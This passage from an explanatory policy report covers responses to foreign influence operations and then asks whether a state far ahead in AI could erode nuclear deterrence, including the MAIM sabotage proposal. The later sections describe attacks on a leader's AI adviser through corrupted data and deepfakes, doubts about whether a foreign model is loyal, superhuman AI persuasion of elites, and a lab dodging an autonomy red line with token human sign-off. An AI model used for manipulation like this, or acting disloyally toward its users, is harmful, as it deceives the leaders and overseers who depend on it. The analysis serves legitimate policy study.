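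RUSI's commentary suggests using Britain's emergency phone alerts to warn people about hostile operations as they develop. It also praises the American and British release of intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The release made it harder for Moscow to use deception to justify the war, but it did not deter the invasion.

Mullins adds that some European governments have used resilience to avoid confrontation. A population that ignores forgeries gives an attacker less reason to make them, but the attacker loses very little by trying again. Colley thinks it more realistic to hope that attackers will move on to easier targets than that they will stop. That would help the country that hardens itself but might lead to more attacks on its neighbors.

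### Taiwan's combination of measures

Taiwan uses most of these responses at once. Its Anti-Infiltration Act of 2019 bans foreign political donations, and prosecutors have used it against businesspeople who funded candidates favoring unification with China. Regulators limit foreign ownership of broadcasters and have fined news outlets for false reports that favored Beijing. A 2024 fraud law also allows fines for social media companies that leave false or misleading content online. Taiwan also has fact-checking groups, media literacy courses and a chatbot that checks claims.

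Colley reports much praise for this approach but little evidence that it deters Beijing. According to Mullins, Taiwanese authorities reported 2.16 million false or biased items linked to China in 2024, 60 percent more than the year before. These figures give no sign that China was deterred, although some of the rise may come from better detection, and China might have done more damage against a less prepared society.

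Taiwan seems to have had more success against drones, at least at first. After Chinese civilian drones began appearing over the island of Kinmen in 2022, Taiwan shot one down, and Diaz reports that the incidents largely stopped. In 2026, however, China began using military-grade drones. Shooting down a drone at a visible border is also a response everyone can see, and a government would find it much harder to respond that way to a false persona.

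The measures have also caused disputes at home. The opposition KMT, which is friendlier to Beijing, accuses the government of hypocrisy for acting against Chinese influence but not American influence. Critics say the main parties themselves use fake accounts and paid commenters. These disputes give Chinese operators more material to exploit.

### Europe's plan and America's cuts

In March 2026 the EEAS published a "FIMI Deterrence Playbook", which treats an influence operation as a supply chain with three layers. The bottom layer is the people who plan and pay for the operation, the middle is the contractors, websites and accounts, and the top is the content that the public sees. The EU would use sanctions, law enforcement, digital regulation and resilience measures against all three, repeatedly and in combination. The reasoning is that an operator can replace a post in seconds but may need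 months to replace a financier or a reliable contractor.

This is a sensible answer to the record of takedowns, but so far it is mostly a plan. The EEAS says officials could use existing tools more strategically and consistently, and need to enforce existing sanctions better. Uren (2026), in *Europe's Cyber Bullets Can't Replace Political Will*, makes a similar criticism of European officials who want new cyber capabilities for striking back. Uren argues that Europe could already have struck back with its existing options if it had been willing to.

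The United States has moved the other way. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. It also limited criminal charges under the foreign agents law, one of the laws used in the Tenet case, to conduct resembling traditional espionage. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced that other offices would absorb the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that such bodies had encouraged the censorship of Americans.

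The American government can still act, but The Regulatory Review describes its enforcement as reactive and case by case, using laws on economic emergencies, money laundering and foreign agents. In March 2026 the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, and Mullins notes that the country has no central body to assess and respond to foreign interference. Executive Order 13848 still allows sanctions for foreign interference in elections, but somebody has to find the interference first. If foreign governments conclude that fewer officials are looking, they will think punishment is less likely, whatever the written penalties.

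### Eleven questions about context

Colley argues that officials should choose responses by judging the circumstances rather than by counting deleted posts. Colley compares counting deleted posts to the Vietnam War practice of American commanders, who counted enemy dead as progress while the South Vietnamese government was failing to win legitimacy.

Colley proposes a checklist called PERSISTENCE to guide that judgment. The letters stand for political conditions, economic costs, regulation, socio-cultural attitudes, information and evidence, systems and processes, technological capability, exposure and attribution, national strategy, cooperation, and evolution and escalation. In one suggested use, officials answer a question about each factor by rating their confidence as high, medium or low. For instance, they might rate their confidence that a sanction will cost the attacker enough to change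 its behavior.

In the port case, the smaller state might find from the checklist that it has good evidence about the imitation newspapers but would struggle politically to justify closing them during an election, because opponents of the port agreement would say the government was silencing them. An early warning about the newspapers might then be better than a ban.

The checklist includes no method for combining the answers. A response that needed all eleven conditions would work only about 31 percent of the time if each condition were 90 percent likely and independent of the others, even though every rating was "high". Most responses will not need all eleven, so officials would have to decide which are essential. Colley calls the rating example oversimplified and asks governments to try the framework and share what they find.

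The review also recommends studies that follow responses over several years, compare countries, and cover images and video as well as text. It calls for specific research on sanctions and law enforcement, including the harm they do. Until researchers do that work, any claim that a particular mix of measures deters attackers is mostly a guess.

### Four strategies and reversible steps

Diaz wrote the four strategies in the Council on Foreign Relations playbook for physical attacks, but they can also help counter influence campaigns. The strategies require different levels of confidence about who the culprit is, and they differ in other ways too.

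| Strategy | When it fits | How it should work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Low stakes, unclear culprit | Keeps options open while evidence accumulates | The attacker takes silence for consent |
| Contain | Low stakes, weak defenses | Makes attacks less successful without a public accusation | The attacker adapts faster than the defenses improve |
| Deter and respond | Moderate or high stakes, a confident attribution and willing allies | Raises the cost of the next attack | The accusation speeds up escalation, or allies take too long to agree |
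| Transform | High stakes and a failure of ordinary deterrence | Breaks up the campaign's infrastructure and changes alliances or diplomatic terms | High cost, escalation and loss of political support |

Diaz favors reversible early steps because certainty often comes too late. In 2023 a Chinese-flagged ship implicated in damage to a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia escaped into Russian waters. The authorities had enough ships to act but no agreed procedure. Unlike letting the ship leave, holding it for inspection would have been reversible.

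NATO began patrols in the Baltic Sea in January 2025, without having to name a culprit before each one, and Diaz says that damage to cables fell afterward. That decline is some of the better evidence for deterrence in the playbook, but Finland had also seized a suspect tanker a few weeks before the patrols began, which may explain part of it.

Reversible responses to an influence campaign could include a temporary label, a pause on advertising or a private request to the suspected state. A public accusation is much harder to take back. But an attacker who expects reversible measures to be brief may wait for them to end.

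### Constant counteraction instead of threats

Some American strategists think that deterrence is the wrong aim for most activity in cyberspace. C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) reported that the political scientist Richard Harknett did not object to the goal of deterrence but thought it did not suit cyberspace. *Cyber Persistence and National Security* (Fischerkeller, 2023) contrasts cyberspace with nuclear and conventional conflict. It argues that nuclear security depends on what the adversary believes will happen, while conventional security depends on matching strategy to whether attack or defense has the advantage. In cyberspace, it argues, states gain security by keeping the initiative in continuous campaigns of faits accomplis that stay below the use of force.

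On this view, networked states are always in contact and always have exploitable weaknesses. A government that threatens to respond later lets its rival accumulate gains in the meantime. The government should instead keep looking for the rival's methods, repair its own weaknesses and disrupt operations as they develop. US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

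Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, call continuous campaigns "an alternative to a deterrence strategy" for activity below the level of armed attack. They accept that threats may prevent cyberattacks as harmful as an armed attack, and that continuous campaigns might eventually have a "deterrent effect", but success does not depend on that effect. In one of their examples, an American mission to Montenegro looked for intruders in computer networks and used what it learned to improve American defenses before the 2020 election. In another, the FBI dismantled a Russian network of hijacked devices in March 2022, before Moscow had used it against the United States.

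The theory describes slow campaigns well because it does not require a defender to decide which small act deserves punishment. In the port case, the smaller state would disrupt each set of false accounts as it found them. But the theory was built for computer networks, where a defender can close the hole an intruder used, and there is no equivalent fix for voters' anger about a port. Colley notes that a specific piece of code can counteract a cyberattack, while the spread of information depends on society, psychology and politics.

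### Escalation and missing proof

Critics worry that constant counteraction could escalate conflict. A second Lawfare article calls the assumption of limited escalation risk the "linchpin" of persistent engagement. *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence* (Healey, 2019) divides the debate between "hawks", who expect counterattacks to push adversaries back toward restraint, and "owls", who fear counterattacks will make them more reckless.

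In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) warn that a reply one state means as measured can look like a new attack to its rival, because each regards its own operations as acceptable and the other's as treachery. They cite the American intelligence assessment that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he saw the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal as American operations against Russia. They also see no clear fall in the number or severity of state cyberattacks since the policy of persistent engagement began in 2018. If attacks continue, the theory behind the policy offers little advice except more engagement.

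Supporters of the policy can point out that the feared escalation has not happened either. Fischerkeller and colleagues say that cyber operations have not caused escalation in daily competition between nuclear powers, though they admit that nobody knows what would happen in a crisis. Chatham House found no evidence that the policy had contributed to significant instability. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) studied cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. That finding weakens the case for deterrence as much as the fear of escalation, and it covers the years before Cyber Command changed its approach.

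Supporters could also argue that attacks would have increased even more without persistent engagement. This may be true, but the same argument could be used to defend the policy after almost any result. Healey and Snyder therefore want the military to say in advance what success would look like, how long it should take and what would count as failure.

Their own example of success involved no counterattack. In 2013 the Obama administration began raising China's theft of commercial secrets at every level of government, and China later drastically reduced such operations, as the security company FireEye confirmed. This is a rare case of a state cutting back hostile activity after a clear demand, though China may have had other reasons, and stealing designs is different from influencing voters. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* takes the middle position that persistent engagement can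 support deterrence but may need explicit communication as well as signals that each side must interpret.

### Cumulative deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, because one failure could destroy a country. Tor (2017), in *'Cumulative Deterrence' as a New Paradigm for Cyber Deterrence*, argues that this standard fits cyber conflict badly and proposes a cumulative approach, much like the one Vonk and colleagues favor. Under this approach, the defender answers repeated attacks with modest measures that gradually teach the attacker what to expect, aiming for fewer or milder attacks over the years. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* similarly calls for swifter, proportionate action against minor intrusions, adapted to each adversary.

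An invented example shows why this takes time. An attacker gains 1 from each act and loses 2 if the defender responds, so it should stop once it puts the chance of a response above one half, which it estimates from the defender's whole record. If the defender has answered one of the last ten acts and then starts answering 80 percent of them, the attacker's estimate passes one half after 14 more acts. If the defender has answered only ten of the last hundred, it takes 134 more acts. A longer record of letting acts pass takes longer to reverse, and the early responses will seem to have failed because the attacker keeps acting in the meantime.

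The attacker also has to notice the responses and understand what they are for. If a platform quietly deletes some accounts, the operator may blame a spam filter. Persistent engagement, by contrast, can succeed by spoiling an operation even if the attacker never learns why it failed. An attacker who gives more weight to recent events would learn faster than in the example, but also forget faster if the responses stopped.

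Cumulative deterrence is as hard to test as persistent engagement, because its supporters can always say that the responses have not yet added up. A government could make it easier to test by deciding beforehand what to measure, such as the number of new operations it traces to a state each year or the market price of a fake account. It would have to keep its detection effort steady for the yearly counts to be comparable.

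### When the response does more harm than the campaign

A government that responds to every small act risks what Mullins calls "strategic exhaustion", which is one reason to reserve deterrence for the gravest acts. Responding can also provoke retaliation. When the United States and European countries restricted RT and Sputnik, Russia took action against Western news outlets, which left those countries with fewer ways to reach Russians.

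RUSI's commentary argues that fears of escalation are legitimate but easily exaggerated, because the Kremlin usually backs down before a stronger rival and timidity encourages it. That may be right, but a response can also do harm at home. Removing a popular account may bring accusations of censorship, and some influencers whom platforms banned in 2020 gained publicity from the ban even as engagement with them fell.

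Publicity can also make a weak operation look strong. Colley thinks Doppelgänger and Spamouflage received far more attention from politicians and the media than their small audiences warranted. If ministers hold a press conference about a video that 500 people have watched, millions may hear its claim, and the operator can show the coverage to its superiors as proof of success. The response then raises the attacker's expected gain. Colley therefore suggests asking first whether a campaign has had enough impact to justify naming its author, and whether covert disruption or private diplomacy would be enough.

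Silence is not always safer, because a false polling date can keep people from voting even if only a few hundred see it. The election office can publish the right date without showing the forgery. If an imitation newspaper has no readers, the smaller state in the port case could say nothing in public, pass the evidence to platforms and hosting companies, and keep a record for later sanctions.

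## Could a state far ahead in AI get round nuclear deterrence by small steps?

A state far ahead in AI might win small concessions from a nuclear-armed rival, but the argument that it could win everything this way depends on abilities nobody has demonstrated. Nuclear deterrence rests on the "second strike", a state's ability to retaliate with devastating force even after a nuclear attack. The threat of such retaliation is believable when the state's survival is at stake, but much harder to believe over a few sabotaged factories, which leaves room for an adversary to take small steps.

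### The argument

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum essay, examines how a state with superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task) could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. To destroy them all in a surprise attack, the state would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo and hit them at the same time. To shoot down the missiles, it would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18. The essay argues that neither method would probably be enough alone.

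The leading state could instead weaken its rival without targeting the rival's nuclear weapons. In the essay's example, the United States wants China to accept Taiwan's independence. It gradually builds such superior conventional forces that China could not win a war over the island, while sophisticated propaganda convinces the Chinese elite that fighting would end in an embarrassing defeat. The leading state could also use automated attacks, each one deniable, to damage a rival's industry, growth and military research. That would widen its lead and strengthen its position for the next demand.

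In Maass's terms, nuclear retaliation has an extremely high r, so a defender should accept any loss unless it is nearly as bad as nuclear war. The argument depends on six premises.

| Premise | How well supported |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI lead becomes a large industrial and military lead before the rival can adapt | Speculative |
| 2. Deniable attacks can seriously damage a major power's economy and research | Such attacks exist, but damage on this scale is speculative |
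| 3. Conventional superiority convinces the rival that it would lose a limited war | Plausible, since the United States already has much stronger conventional forces than Russia |
| 4. AI persuasion makes the rival's elite give way | Speculative; experiments have shifted voters' attitudes, not leaders' decisions about war |
| 5. Neither a single step nor the visible pattern provokes nuclear use | Speculative |
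| 6. The losses add up until the rival cannot resist | Disputed; the Soviet Union collapsed with its arsenal intact, but the arms race was only one cause |

The fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy because it has to hold at every step. The attacker also needs the rival to judge each step separately, although a campaign large enough to cripple a major economy would be hard to miss.

The essay predicts that the strategy would work better against some states than others. China could probably protect itself because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but, in the essay's assessment, almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to dominate. Nuclear weapons would mainly delay a state's defeat, and the state could use the extra time only if it had access to advanced AI. The forecast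 about Russia describes economic decline more than coercion, since Russia could lose influence without anyone making a demand.

### Why resolve may matter more than power

In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued against the idea that a lead in AI would let one state dominate other nuclear powers. Winter-Levy said that bargaining between nuclear states depends less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the issue and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore hold out when its territory or its government's survival is at stake.

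Suppose two states each value avoiding nuclear war at 1,000, and a province is worth 100 to its owner and 10 to its rival. The owner should be willing to run a risk of war of up to 10 percent to keep the province, while the rival should accept only 1 percent to take it. Dividing the province into 100 equal pieces lowers those limits to 0.1 and 0.01 percent per piece, but the owner should still accept ten times as much risk as the rival. Taking the province piece by piece helps the rival only if the owner cares disproportionately little about each piece, or cannot make a believable threat that carries such a small risk. Both seem quite likely for an uninhabited reef or a brief power cut.

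The historical record mostly supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but this has given Washington only limited influence over Moscow. Winter-Levy called the record of economic sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". The United States also lost wars in Vietnam and against the Taliban, despite overwhelming technological superiority over opponents that had no nuclear weapons.

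These cases are better evidence about large demands than small ones. North Korea's refusal to give up its arsenal does not show that it would resist a long series of minor losses, especially if it could not tell who caused them. None of these contests involved the kind of AI lead imagined in the essay. Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies might "route around nuclear weapons", but expects deterrence to keep limiting what states can do as long as nuclear weapons can still devastate an enemy's cities.

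Both sides of the debate agree that speed matters. If AI improves a state's military abilities faster than its rivals can adapt, the rivals may be temporarily vulnerable. Winter-Levy noted that rivals might not notice if the leading state became much better at analyzing intelligence it already collected. They would notice millions of ocean sensors or a vast missile defense system, and would have time to respond with decoys, more warheads or new ways of delivering them.

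Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that they could keep up. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defense has to spend ten times as much as the offense. If AI did most of the design and engineering work and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the offense would have to spend ten times as much as the defense. Pimpale thinks such savings could make a disarming first strike realistic by the mid-2030s. The leading state could build toward this capability gradually, since no single satellite or interceptor would look like a reason for war. But the forecast assumes that AI's progress in software will extend to aerospace engineering, and that governments will trust an enormous system they can never fully test.

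### A limit that nobody can locate

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that it is very hard to predict when a demand "stops being sub-nuclear". A leader may endure a lot of pain without escalating or react violently to a minor provocation, depending on domestic politics, fears for the government's survival and even personal honor. The attacker's AI would therefore have to predict or manipulate the decisions of a few particular people. It would have few past nuclear crises to learn from and could not safely rehearse a new one.

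This uncertainty deters because the possible loss is so large. If an attacker would lose 1,000 times as much in a nuclear war as it gains from a step, the step is not worth taking once the risk of war exceeds one in 1,000. The uncertainty can therefore deter an attacker that thinks retaliation is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

The same uncertainty is dangerous because an attacker may go ahead anyway. If each of 20 steps carried an independent 2 percent risk of nuclear war, the risk over the whole campaign would be about 33 percent. An attacker that took 19 steps without a response might conclude that the steps were safe when it had only been lucky.

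Deniable attacks are also dangerous because the victim may misunderstand them. Winter-Levy warned that anything resembling a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system could start a spiral of escalation. An operation intended only to slow weapons factories might spread to military networks and look like preparation for a first strike.

Fear of losing the ability to retaliate can be destabilizing even if that ability is still secure. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons, shorten the time leaders have to decide, and rely more on launching missiles before an incoming attack lands. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but it could also discourage a first strike because nobody could be sure it would succeed. The risk of an accidental war may therefore grow even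 if leaders feel safer from a surprise attack.

### Would an AI adviser protect a leader?

The essay tentatively predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on an unaided person but not on a leader with defensive AI advisers. Leaders would trust their own systems more than foreign messages, and those systems would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. An AI adviser could also keep track of small hostile acts that busy officials might treat as unrelated.

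True claims may not be more persuasive than false ones, since the more persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments tended to be less accurate. A leader who received conflicting, confidently worded advice from two AI systems might have no time to check which was right.

A truthful adviser would also offer little protection if the threat were true. In the Taiwan example, the propaganda's message to Chinese officials is that they would lose a war. If the United States really had overwhelming superiority, an honest adviser would agree. It could still point out that China would have choices even if it would lose a conventional war, or suggest concessions that would not invite further demands.

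An attacker could also target the AI adviser. The Modern War Institute article describes how corrupted data and false sensor readings could mislead military AI, and how deepfakes could imitate people in the nuclear chain of command. A state that could not build its own advanced AI might have to rely on a foreign model without being sure that it was loyal. Defensive advisers would therefore be more useful to states such as China, which can build and inspect their own systems, than to the smaller nuclear powers that the essay identifies as most vulnerable.

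### Deterring the build-up of AI

A lagging state could try to stop its rival from gaining a decisive AI lead. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to do this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance through AI. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to disable a project before it succeeds.

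Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose "intelligence recursion" as the main red line. This means AI research and development that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. They argue that the first state to get this far could quickly leave its rivals behind or lose control of what it had built. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the original proposal also listed highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities.

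The threatened responses form a ladder.

1. Spies watch the rival's AI laboratories and data centers.
2. Covert sabotage interferes with a project that seems dangerous.
3. Open cyberattacks show that the sabotage was deliberate and could get worse.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centers or their power supplies.
5. Broader hostilities threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each rung of the escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to stop and negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues offered MAIM both as a description of how states would behave and as a policy for making that behavior safer through inspections and talks about which projects are unacceptable.

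In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the description is to be right, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. The estimates are personal judgments, and lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, while raising each by ten gives 39 percent.

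### How a rival could slice the line

Progress in AI may never present a government with one unmistakable event, as a nuclear attack would. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem". The leading state could slowly add computing capacity and train slightly larger models, giving its rival no obvious moment to act. MIRI makes the same criticism of drawing the line at automated research, because it expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly.

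The word "fully" in the definition also leaves a gap. Suppose AI systems do 60 percent of a laboratory's research and the share rises by two points a month. Each month looks much like the last, but after 20 months the systems do everything. If the laboratory then asked one engineer to approve each experiment, it could deny that the research was fully autonomous. A stricter line at 60 percent would be arbitrary, and a foreign government could hardly measure the share.

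Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it is meant to prevent. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A rule that ignores context may stop harmless work, but it is also harder for an ambitious laboratory to argue its way around.

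A rival also has to see the line being crossed. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters. The Modern War Institute article predicts that superintelligence will leave no equivalent evidence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips, meant for an ordinary cloud computing service, for a military threat and sabotage it, or it might miss a new model design that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models.

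Inspections would make such errors less likely, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research is a usable red line and that deterrence does not need a perfectly precise one. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. States could leave the exact limit ambiguous and clarify it in continuing talks. If talks failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

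As an example of useful ambiguity, they cite American warnings that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though the threshold is vague. This supports their claim that vague threats can deter, but it is weaker evidence that such threats would deter slow progress inside a laboratory, because a national blackout is sudden and everyone would notice it.

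Sabotage may also be misread. A laboratory could mistake covert interference for a technical fault. If it did recognize sabotage, it might hide its work better instead of stopping. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, a sample the essay describes as small, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but never halted it. The lower rungs of the MAIM ladder closely resemble the deniable attacks on research and industry in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, so a rival might see an attempt at domination in sabotage that a state meant as a defense against it.

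### Earlier limits and reassurance

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both are easier to observe than the autonomy of a research team. This would also delay some useful AI. The line would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a limit set at one-eighth of today's requirement would stop working after three years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any deterrence regime for AI to be temporary for this kind of reason, but also warns that an unrestrained race would risk escalation.

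Other researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient so that attacking it would achieve less. Their proposal conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable and treats some efforts to protect them as escalation.

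*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could make public commitments, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models. But a government's promise may mean little once that government has far more power, and a later president may want different things. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more practical if rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible or whether the United States would exploit one. A rival with those doubts might need only modest evidence of restraint to decide against a preventive attack.
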